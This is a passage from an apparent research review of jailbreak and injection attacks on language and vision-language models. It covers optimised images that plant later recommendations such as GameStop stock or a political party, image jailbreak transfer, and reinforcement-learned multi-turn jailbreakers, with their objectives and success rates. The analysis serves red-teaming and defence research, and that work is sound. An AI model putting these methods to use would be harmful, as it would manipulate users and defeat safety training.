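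Images are also easier to optimize than text. GCG has to test hundreds of token swaps at every step, but pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker can use ordinary gradient descent. This leaves more computing power for training the attack on several conversation histories.

A text suffix in the first message would also stay in the input. The more important differences are who writes the later messages and what the attack is for. A jailbreak suffix is typed by the attacker, who can repeat it at any turn, whereas the user in the main image experiment is the victim, so the attacker has to prepare for messages that someone else will write. The image attack also tries to make the model give particular recommendations, which it has less reason to refuse than a harmful request. The results therefore don't show that an image, let alone a suffix, could overcome safety training after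 25 turns.

### A normal first answer and a planted later one

*Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2026) describes a scenario in which an attacker posts an attractive photograph online. Someone downloads it, asks a model where it was taken, and then chats about other things. When that person eventually asks which stock to buy, the model recommends GameStop.

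Let $x$ be the original picture and $\tilde x$ the altered one. Let $p_0$ be an ordinary first question with its normal answer $y_0$, and $p^*$ the trigger question with the planted answer $y^*$. If $h_k$ is the history before turn $k$, the search looks for

$$\max_{\tilde x}\;\; \log P_M(y_0 \mid \tilde x, p_0) + \log P_M(y^* \mid \tilde x, h_k, p^*), \qquad \|\tilde x - x\|_\infty \le \tfrac{8}{255}.$$

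The constraint keeps the change to the image hard to see. Each pixel's color values can rise or fall by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

The term with $y_0$ rewards a normal answer to the opening question. Without it, the search can produce an image that makes the model recommend GameStop whatever the user asks, which would soon make users suspicious. The term with $y^*$ rewards the planted answer to the trigger question after a given conversation history.

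The search changes that history as it runs, which Schlarmann and Hein call context-cycling. It starts with only the opening question and its answer, adds another exchange every five steps until the trigger question comes at turn 8, and then returns to the shortest history. With seven history lengths, each cycle takes 35 steps, so the full 2,000-step search goes through about 57 cycles. This extends the idea of the two-turn suffix search to more turns.

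The seven training histories all come from the start of the same conversation, so they vary much more in length than in content. They contain up to six questions, on topics such as budgeting apps and slow Wi-Fi, always in the same order. The model's replies are also fixed, and are the ones it gave under normal conditions.

### Conversations of up to 27 turns

Schlarmann and Hein attacked three open models with seven to nine billion parameters: Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. Their four planted answers recommended a phone, a nonexistent car (the "Apple iCar"), a stock and a political party. For each answer, they optimized 20 pictures separately, so one picture accounts for 5 percentage points of a success rate.

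Gemini and ChatGPT models wrote three lists of 25 questions to put between the opening question and the trigger in the tests. One list began with the six questions from training. Another covered equally varied subjects but shared no questions with training. The last was a connected conversation about planning a holiday. The longest tests had 27 turns, over three times as many as the longest training history.

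During the test, the model wrote new replies to all these questions with the altered picture in its input, so the attack could influence the conversation history in which it later had to work.

A conversation counted as a success only if the model gave the planted recommendation after the trigger question and had not mentioned it in any earlier reply. A program checked both conditions by searching for keywords. Four people looked at a sample of replies from conversations the program had scored as successes and agreed with it every time. They saw no conversations that the program had scored as failures, so they could not have caught any successes it missed. For example, the program would reject a reply that recommended GameStop but also mentioned Apple shares.

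The paper reports that the attack worked on at least some pictures for every model and every planted answer, even when more than 10,000 tokens of conversation came before the trigger. It also worked with both lists of new questions. Rewording the opening and trigger questions lowered the success rate slightly.

Qwen3-VL was generally harder to attack than the older Qwen2.5-VL. In one example, Qwen3-VL recommended an Apple iMac to a user who wanted a car and then explained that an iMac is a computer. LLaVA-OneVision was the easiest to attack in most tests with mixed subjects. The paper also calls it the least robust model in the holiday conversation, but presents this as a contrast, so "least" may be a mistake for "most".

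An attacker doesn't need a high average success rate, because they can test many pictures in advance and post only the ones that work, just as they could pick the best of fifty suffixes. But the models' outputs are partly random, so a picture that worked in one test conversation may fail in the next.

### What the varied histories add

To find out which parts of the method matter, Schlarmann and Hein compared four versions on Qwen3-VL with the GameStop recommendation.

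| Version | Trained for a normal first answer | History in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn attack | no | none | almost no success after the first turn |
| With a normal first answer | yes | none | better, but only in very short conversations |
| With a fixed history | yes | one, of eight turns | much better at most lengths |
| Full method | yes | seven lengths in rotation | best, especially after several turns |

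A picture can fail by this measure because its effect wears off or because the planted answer appears too early. The single-turn version had both problems. It produced the planted answer after the trigger in a small share of conversations, and it leaked that answer into unrelated replies more often than any other version. Its near-total failure after the first turn therefore doesn't mean the picture had stopped affecting the model.

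Training for a normal first answer greatly reduced leaks but did not make the attack last. Rotating the histories made the attack more persistent, with the planted answer appearing more often after the trigger, but left leaks about as common as with a fixed history. Leaks hardly increased with the length of the conversation, so pictures that leaked usually did so early.

Increasing training from 500 to 2,000 steps clearly raised the success rate, but with 8,000 steps the attack did worse in the holiday conversation, which Schlarmann and Hein interpret as overfitting. Zou and colleagues' suffixes had likewise transferred best to commercial chatbots halfway through the search.

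The comparison of the four versions uses one model and one planted answer, and with 20 pictures per curve, curves that lie close together could easily differ by chance. The gap between the single-turn version and the full method is far too large to be due to chance. The smaller advantage of training on seven history lengths rather than one fixed history needs to be confirmed on the other models.

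### Transfer to fine-tuned versions

Companies often build products by fine-tuning public models. Schlarmann and Hein optimized images on Qwen3-VL to produce the GameStop recommendation, then tested them unchanged on two fine-tuned versions of that model, one adapted to Southeast Asian languages and the other to medicine. The success rates were close to those on Qwen3-VL, including in long conversations.

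This finding is more favorable to the attacker than earlier work suggested. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind AttnGCG, found in *Simulated Ensemble Attack* that ordinary image jailbreaks made on Qwen2-VL rarely worked on fine-tuned versions of the model. To address this, they added random noise to the weights of the vision encoder, the part that processes the picture, at every step of the search. In each layer, the standard deviation of the noise was 30% of the standard deviation of the weights. A picture that works despite this noise should also tolerate the smaller, more orderly changes that fine-tuning makes.

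The attack combines the noise with a written instruction for how the model should begin its reply. Its reported success rates are above 86.5% on fine-tuned versions, including some fine-tuned for safety. The judge counted a success when the reply contained the requested agreeing phrase and no stock refusal. The instruction specifies that phrase, so some of the successes may be due to the text instead of the image. On a separate test of offensive language, about 49.5% of the replies were toxic.

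The GameStop pictures may have transferred without any such noise because the two derivatives stayed closer to their base model than the models that Wang and colleagues trained did. A stock recommendation may also be easier to carry over than a jailbreak, because fine-tuning doesn't teach the model to refuse it. Training on many histories might also make a picture less sensitive to small changes in the weights, but nobody has tested this by comparing the four versions on the derivatives.

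### Failures between unrelated models

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested image attacks on more than 40 open models, with no limit on how much the image could change. An optimized image always broke the model it was made for, usually within 500 steps, and worked on many different harmful requests. It had little or no effect on models that weren't closely related to the source model, even when they shared its vision encoder or language model.

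They then optimized pictures on eight models at once, which is a standard way to improve transfer. Each picture broke all eight models but failed on every model outside the group. Breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one. The search apparently had enough freedom to break each model in a separate way, without finding a weakness they all shared.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested near copies of the attacked model to see how similar two models must be for an image attack to transfer. Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and useful each reply was, and they converted its ratings to percentages, so the scores are average ratings rather than success rates. The attacked model scored about 87.5%. Models that started from the same weights but were trained on extra data rose from about 15% without the attack to 40–60% with it.

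Further training also weakened the attack. Schaeffer and colleagues made an image to attack a model that had seen its training data once, then tried it on later versions of the same model. The version that had seen the data three times scored about 40% with the image and about 30% without it, so the image had lost most of its effect although only the amount of training had changed. Knowing that a model is a fine-tuned version of the original is therefore not enough to predict transfer, because the retraining could be light or heavy.

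Pictures optimized on eight near copies of a target model came close to the maximum score on it, except that none transferred to a model whose connector had gone through a separate first stage of training. The connector passes the vision encoder's output to the language model, and Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that it strongly influences whether a picture transfers.

Niu and colleagues (2024) had reported that image jailbreaks transfer to several open models, but they counted any reply without a stock refusal as a success and gave no success rates without the attack. Schaeffer and colleagues took that paper's example of a successful transfer and sent the same request to the target model without the image. The reply was nearly identical. They also found that random sampling alone changed success rates by 10 points, more than many of the differences Niu and colleagues reported.

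### Why suffixes transferred where pictures failed

One possible reason is that a picture gives the search too much freedom. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 allow about $10^{104}$ different suffixes. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three color values each allows $256^{786{,}432}$, or about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that attackers may need to restrict the picture to make it transfer. The limit of 8 steps in either direction does little to reduce this freedom, since it still leaves about $10^{185{,}000}$ possible pictures at the 224 by 224 pixels that Schlarmann and Hein used.

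Gupta and colleagues, a group that includes two of the 2024 researchers, offer another explanation. They argue that when two models' internal coordinates differ, attacks on text can still transfer between them but attacks on internal vectors can't. In a vision-language model, the encoder and connector turn an image into vectors that enter the language model alongside the text, so they regard an image as closer to a change in the model's internal values than to ordinary input. In support, they found that image jailbreaks do transfer when two models' vectors after the connector are closely aligned. Their GCG suffixes also transferred within the model family that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used, where images had failed to transfer.

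The mathematical argument doesn't fully explain the failures, because the attacker changes pixels, which each model processes with its own encoder. Two models that gave the same output for every picture would be equally vulnerable to an altered one, even if their internal coordinates differed. The failures therefore imply that the models respond differently to strange pictures, and the theory doesn't explain why they differ more on these than on strange text. Image attacks can transfer between some models. When Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, altered images worked nearly as well on new classifiers as on the ones used in the search.

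*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) follows the suggestion to restrict the picture. Its method, UltraBreak, transforms and smooths the pattern during the search, and rewards replies for having the right meaning rather than one exact wording. The paper reports strong transfer to models outside the search and attributes earlier failures to overfitting to a single source model. Overfitting to one model can't be the full explanation, since pictures optimized on eight models also failed. But the result suggests that the 2024 failures were due to the search methods of the time as well as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues had said explicitly that they were not ruling out transferable image attacks.

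### Training over histories and training over models

Context-cycling and weight noise both make an attack more robust by varying something during the search. If $\ell_M(h,p,\tilde x)$ is the loss for an altered picture, context-cycling averages it over histories $h$ for one model $M$. Weight noise averages it over slightly different models with no earlier turns. An attacker who wanted both kinds of robustness could minimize

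$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal M|\,|\mathcal H|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal M}\sum_{h\in\mathcal H}\ell_M(h,p,\tilde x)$$

over a set of models $\mathcal M$ and a set of histories $\mathcal H$. Neither method does this, and success with one kind of variation gives little reason to expect success with the other. The single-turn picture worked on its own model and failed once the conversation continued. The 2024 pictures handled many different requests on their own model and failed on others in the very first message.

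| Target | First message | After many turns |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | works | works if the search included earlier turns |
| Near copy or fine-tuned version | varies from almost none to near the maximum | works on two derivatives of Qwen3-VL |
| Unrelated model | little or none in 2024; UltraBreak reports success | no result from these studies |

The empty cell could be tested without a new search. Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision use the same language model, Qwen3-8B, with different vision encoders, and Schlarmann and Hein already have pictures that work in long conversations on each. The 2024 results suggest that these pictures would fail if swapped between the two models, because sharing a language model did not help in those experiments.

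## Attacks that adapt to each reply

The image attacks had to work with messages that somebody else would write, so the search for them covered many possible conversation histories. An attacker who writes the user's messages can avoid most of that work by choosing each message to fit the model's last reply. The attack then has no fixed text to transfer to another conversation.

### What each kind of attack can use

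Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA-Auto*, separate the two kinds of attack by what the attacker knows when writing a message. A static attacker sees only the harmful request $p$ and writes all $T$ messages before the conversation opens:

$$(u_1,\dots,u_T) \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid p).$$

An adaptive attacker writes one message at a time:

$$u_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid p,\; u_{<t},\; r_{<t},\; v_{<t}).$$

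Here $\pi$ is the attacker's policy (a possibly random rule for choosing messages), $u_{<t}$ and $r_{<t}$ are the earlier messages and replies, and $v_{<t}$ are scores from an evaluator that many such attacks run after every reply. The notation follows the earlier sections rather than the paper. In both cases a separate judge scores the last reply.

A universal suffix uses even less information than a static plan, because the suffix doesn't depend on $p$ either. GCG adapts to a model during its search, but the search ends before the conversation begins. TAP and AutoInject, from the agent trials, adapt between attempts, but each attempt starts afresh.

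Some adaptive attacks also edit the conversation history. When the target refuses, they delete both the refused message and the refusal from its context, then send a milder message. In the odds formula, this removes a term that counted against the attacker.

The advantage of reading replies is easy to write down for two turns. Let $A(h_2,u_2)$ be the chance that the second message succeeds after history $h_2$, which contains the first message and its reply. The best static and adaptive attacks achieve

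$$\max_{u_1}\,\max_{u_2}\; \mathbb{E}_{r_1}\!\left[A(h_2,u_2)\right] \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{u_1}\; \mathbb{E}_{r_1}\!\left[\max_{u_2} A(h_2,u_2)\right].$$

An adaptive attacker's best success rate is never lower than a static attacker's, since the adaptive attacker can ignore the reply. Suppose the target partly answers the first message half the time and refuses it otherwise. One follow-up succeeds 80% of the time after a partial answer and 10% after a refusal, and another succeeds 20% and 50% of the time. A static attacker gets at most 45%, by always sending the first follow-up. An adaptive attacker gets 65%, by sending the first after a partial answer and the second after a refusal. The adaptive attacker needs some workable message for each history that comes up, which is a weaker requirement than a single message that works for every history.

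The inequality compares the best possible attackers, but real attackers can misread replies. Feng and colleagues tested an untrained Qwen2.5-7B as an attacker. It stopped attacking after 35.0% of outright refusals and continued after 56.9% of replies that had complied but added a disclaimer.

### Static plans and adaptive attackers on the same targets

*SEMA-Auto* tests both kinds of attack on the same models with the same outside judges. Crescendo, the gradual method, builds on the target's own answers. X-Teaming drafts a plan and revises it as the replies come in. TRACE and SEMA-Auto, the paper's own method, use reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write the next message, and SEMA-Auto also learns when to stop. SEMA, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, trains a model to write the whole conversation in advance.

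The three trained attackers learned by attacking Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the percentage of 159 HarmBench requests for which the attack succeeded in a single conversation, as judged by HarmBench's classifier. The last column is the average over five targets, two of which are not in the table.

| Attack | Kind | Turns allowed | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
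| SEMA | static | 7 | 73.0 | 62.9 | 43.4 | 67.4 |
| Crescendo | adaptive | 10 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 30.8 | 42.8 |
| X-Teaming | adaptive | 7 | 50.3 | 52.8 | 37.7 | 52.2 |
| TRACE | adaptive | 10 | 77.4 | 57.9 | 30.2 | 67.9 |
| SEMA-Auto | adaptive | 10 | 77.4 | 80.5 | 66.7 | 82.2 |

A trained static plan easily beat two well-known adaptive methods, so reading the replies matters less than knowing what to write. The closest comparison is between SEMA, which is static, and SEMA-Auto, which is adaptive and leads by 15 points. But the two also differ in the language model they started from, the model that scored them during training and the number of turns allowed. A version of SEMA-Auto built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama averaged 72.1%, less than five points above SEMA. On AdvBench, under a stricter judge, that version scored 74.7% and SEMA 74.5%. SEMA's attacker has 8 billion parameters, so the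 adaptive attacker performed well for its size, but the size of the advantage clearly depends on the attacker's model.

The scoring rule also favors attackers that can stop once they get a harmful answer. The judge reads only the last reply, so a static plan that gets a harmful answer to its fourth message and a refusal to its seventh counts as a failure. If a harmful reply at any of the first ten turns counts as a success instead, SEMA's average on HarmBench rises to 83.8% and SEMA-Auto's to 88.8%, which cuts the gap from 15 points to five. On AdvBench, SEMA's static plans then score slightly higher than SEMA-Auto, at 88.6% against 87.0%. The average for GOAT, an adaptive attack that always runs for ten turns, rises from 17.6% to 63.0% under the same change.

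Counting a harmful answer at any turn as a success is closer to what matters in practice, because a person who reads the conversation can keep that answer and ignore the rest. It also gives longer attacks more chances to succeed. SEMA always sends seven messages, while the adaptive SEMA-Auto sends 3.7 on average. When Feng and colleagues counted only the first three turns, SEMA succeeded on 75.3% of requests and SEMA-Auto on 86.2%, so SEMA-Auto does succeed sooner.

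An attack that stops as soon as its own evaluator passes a reply can also stop on a false success. Suppose the evaluator wrongly passes 5% of harmless replies. Over ten harmless replies, the chance that it passes at least one is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. If the same evaluator is also the final judge, it will probably count that reply as a success. TRACE uses the HarmBench classifier in both roles and ties with SEMA-Auto at 77.4% on Llama-3.1-8B. Under the stricter judge, TRACE gets 42.1% on that model and SEMA-Auto gets 52.8%. SEMA-Auto's average over the five targets falls from 82.2% to 54.0% with that judge, a bigger change than most of the differences between attacks.

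### Extra turns and extra tries

A conversation with several turns lets an attacker adapt to the target's replies, spread a request over several messages, and make more attempts. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines multi-turn attacks that don't adapt to replies. Its benchmark contains 10,389 scripts of two to six user messages, covering 2,665 harmful requests. A language model wrote the scripts in advance, and the target's replies don't change them.

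For comparison, ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write adversarial suffixes, wrote one-message attacks for the requests behind the multi-turn scripts. The scripts succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories where single messages did worst, six-turn scripts raised the success rate by as much as 44.8%.

This comparison favors the scripts. During construction, Song and colleagues kept a script only if it succeeded in at least three quarters of the pairings of target model and judge, while the one-message attacks did not have to pass this test. Picking the categories where one-message attacks did worst also makes a large gain more likely.

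A smaller experiment avoids most of the selection. The researchers used their trained generators, without further training, to write conversations for 50 new requests from a different dataset. The table gives the percentage that succeeded.

| Target | Original request, one turn | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
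| Qwen3-8B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 16.8 |

The gains are between 3 and 13 points, and on Llama the longest conversations did worse than the medium ones. The first column also contains plain requests with no attack, so these gains don't show that several messages work better than one well-made message.

The results of both experiments depend heavily on which model judges the replies. On the DeepSeek model, the benchmark's scripts succeeded 83.3% of the time when Llama Guard judged the replies and 26.6% when GPT-4o-mini did. When people checked a sample of the DeepSeek model's replies, Llama Guard agreed with them on 77.2% but flagged 60% of the harmless ones. GPT-4o-mini agreed with them on only 13.4%.

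*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) reports one of the larger gains from adding turns. Grok-3-mini disguises an AdvBench request, then uses the target's refusal to write a new version in the same conversation. It continues until an evaluator based on GPT-4o-mini judges the attack successful or the turns run out. It also keeps a record of which approaches worked on earlier requests. The highest success rate was 86%, on Llama-3.1-8B, and the paper reports a gain of up to 51% over a single turn. Assuming both figures are for Llama-3.1-8B, its single-turn rate was 35% if the gain is in percentage points, or 57% if it is relative.

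Even the larger gain might come from repetition. If each of five independent tries had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed in $1-0.65^5$, or 88%, of cases, slightly more than AutoAdv achieved. Real tries are not independent, since a request that fails once is more likely to fail again, so repeating the first message would probably do worse than 88%. Still, the comparison can't show how much the adaptation added, because the one-turn attack didn't get as many tries. The evaluator that scores the replies also ends the conversation, so each extra turn gives it another chance to score a failed attack as a success.

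### How much of the history an attack still needs

An attack that took five turns to develop may not need five turns to work. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested this by removing the earliest messages from finished attacks. They took the last $k$ messages up to some turn $j$ and sent them, unchanged, in a new conversation in which the target wrote new replies. If $v_j$ is the score that the original attack had reached at turn $j$, $\tilde v_{j,k}$ the score of the shortened one and $\epsilon$ a small tolerance, the effective horizon is

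$$H = \min\{\,k \in \{1,\dots,j\} : \tilde v_{j,k} \ge v_j - \epsilon\,\}.$$

They applied this to successful attacks of at most five turns by X-Teaming and by TROJail, another attacker trained with reinforcement learning. In two-turn attacks, $H/j$ averaged 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail. The ratio can only be 0.5 or 1 with two turns, so the last message alone was enough in about 54% of X-Teaming's attacks and 64% of TROJail's. For longer attacks, the average was mostly between 0.5 and 0.6. It was 0.51 across 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming, which means that the last two or three messages usually did as well as all five.

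Taking the shortest sequence that works may underestimate the horizon. If the target samples its replies, each length is a new try, and some short sequences will succeed by luck. The horizon is also undefined when no length, including the full conversation, recovers the score. A finished attack may therefore fail when the attacker sends it again, even on the model it was made for.

Early messages can make an attack less likely to succeed. Wei and colleagues gave failed X-Teaming attacks five more turns under three conditions. Across six targets, continuing from the full conversation raised the success rate by an average of 8.8 percentage points. Returning to the highest-scoring turn and keeping everything before it raised the rate by 10.5 points, and returning to that turn with only the messages it needed raised it by 17.4. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the final success rates were 22.0%, 25.1% and 33.9%,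 respectively. The third condition used more queries than the others because finding the shortened history requires extra replays on the target.

Wei and colleagues caution that these results don't make the early turns useless. X-Teaming may have needed the first two replies to find what to ask in the third message. In that case, the conversation works partly as a search, much like GCG's 500 steps, and produces a shorter attack with fixed text. That would explain how turns can help an attacker a great deal even though half of them can be removed afterward. It also suggests that a defender shouldn't count on a long history of suspicious messages before a harmful answer.

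Other methods shorten the attack to one message. M2S, which Wei and colleagues contrast with their own approach, rewrites a multi-turn attack as a single prompt that can include information from the entire dialogue. If this prompt succeeds, the information didn't have to arrive in separate turns, but the early messages may still have contributed. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) puts a simulated dialogue into a single call. Like the exchanges that Anil and colleagues used, this dialogue is invented, so the attacker has no replies to adapt to.

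### Moving a conversation or a policy to another model

After an adaptive attack succeeds, the attacker can replay its user messages against another model as a static attack. This is more likely to fail than reusing a suffix at the start of a conversation, because the new model's replies will be different and a later message may refer to something that isn't in them.

*MultiBreak* comes closest to such a test, although its scripts never depended on a target's replies. Song and colleagues built 880 scripts using the open model GPT-OSS-20B as the only target, then ran them on GPT-5. According to Llama Guard, the scripts succeeded 36.5% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B and 32.4% on GPT-5, so the success rate on GPT-5 was nearly 90% of the original. Both models come from OpenAI, which may have helped the scripts transfer.

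With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the new scripts scored 53.5% and 54.9%. But CoSafe, an older set of scripts that Llama Guard scored at 0.6%, also scored 51.9% on GPT-5 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The new and old scripts hardly differ by GPT-4o-mini's scores, so the evidence for transfer depends on Llama Guard's.

An attacker can transfer a policy instead of a transcript, and the policy then writes new messages for the new target. SEMA's plans don't depend on the target, so trying them on another model amounts to reusing fixed scripts, whereas SEMA-Auto adapts to the target's replies. When the target changed from Llama-3.1-8B to DeepSeek-V4-Flash on HarmBench, SEMA kept 59% of its success rate and SEMA-Auto kept 86%. However, the version of SEMA-Auto with the 3-billion-parameter attacker kept only 65%, and TRACE, which is also adaptive, kept 39%. These results suggest that an adaptive policy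 can transfer better than a fixed plan, but doesn't always.

Neither kind transferred well to more resistant models. The next table compares the original attackers with versions that Feng and colleagues retrained directly against each target. Success rates are percentages on HarmBench, as judged by its classifier. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Target | SEMA, trained on Llama | SEMA-Auto, trained on Llama | SEMA, trained on the target | SEMA-Auto, trained on the target |
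|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.5 | 10.1 | 61.6 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 40.9 | 53.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 54.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 26.4 | 38.4 |

Adapting during the conversation added 2.5 or 2.6 points for the attackers trained on Llama and between 12 and 19 points for those retrained on the target. Retraining added far more than adapting did, so that a retrained attacker using a static plan did many times better than an adaptive attacker trained only on Llama. As with suffixes, an attack's low success rate on a new model is weak evidence of what a new search on that model would find.

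Feng and colleagues' standard settings use about 35,000 practice conversations before the test begins (416 requests, 28 conversations per request and three passes through the data). A success rate for "one attempt" doesn't count these conversations.

The figures for the newest models may also overstate the harm. SEMA-Auto's figure on GPT-6 Astra drops from 38.4% to 18.9% under the stricter judge. In one example from the paper, GPT-5.4 refused to give working instructions and offered a non-operational version for a story. After one more request, it gave a final reply that all three judges counted as a jailbreak. The paper prints only the beginning and end of that reply, so readers can't check whether it contained anything usable.

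### The missing comparison

None of these four studies runs a GCG suffix and an adaptive attack on the same model with the same judge and budget. *SEMA-Auto* does not include a GCG suffix among its static attacks. *MultiBreak* compares generated suffixes with scripts, but its separate test of adaptive attacks leaves the suffixes out. In that test, X-Teaming succeeded on 49.9% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini with one attempt, while the benchmark's fixed scripts reached 71.0%, but those scripts had already been selected for success.

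The agent trials by Hofer and colleagues came closer, and in them TAP did better against GPT-5 than the transferred GCG strings did. But TAP had searched on GPT-5, while the GCG strings had been optimized on other models, so TAP's advantage could come from the type of attack, its access to the target, or both.

A fair test would allow each attack the same number of messages to the target, counting those sent during training or search, and would score the results with a final judge that none of the attacks used. If an adaptive attack gets ten messages, the suffix attack should also get ten, with either one suffix repeated or ten different ones. A control should send the plain request ten times, because on a model that samples its replies, some of the success of both attacks will come from asking again.
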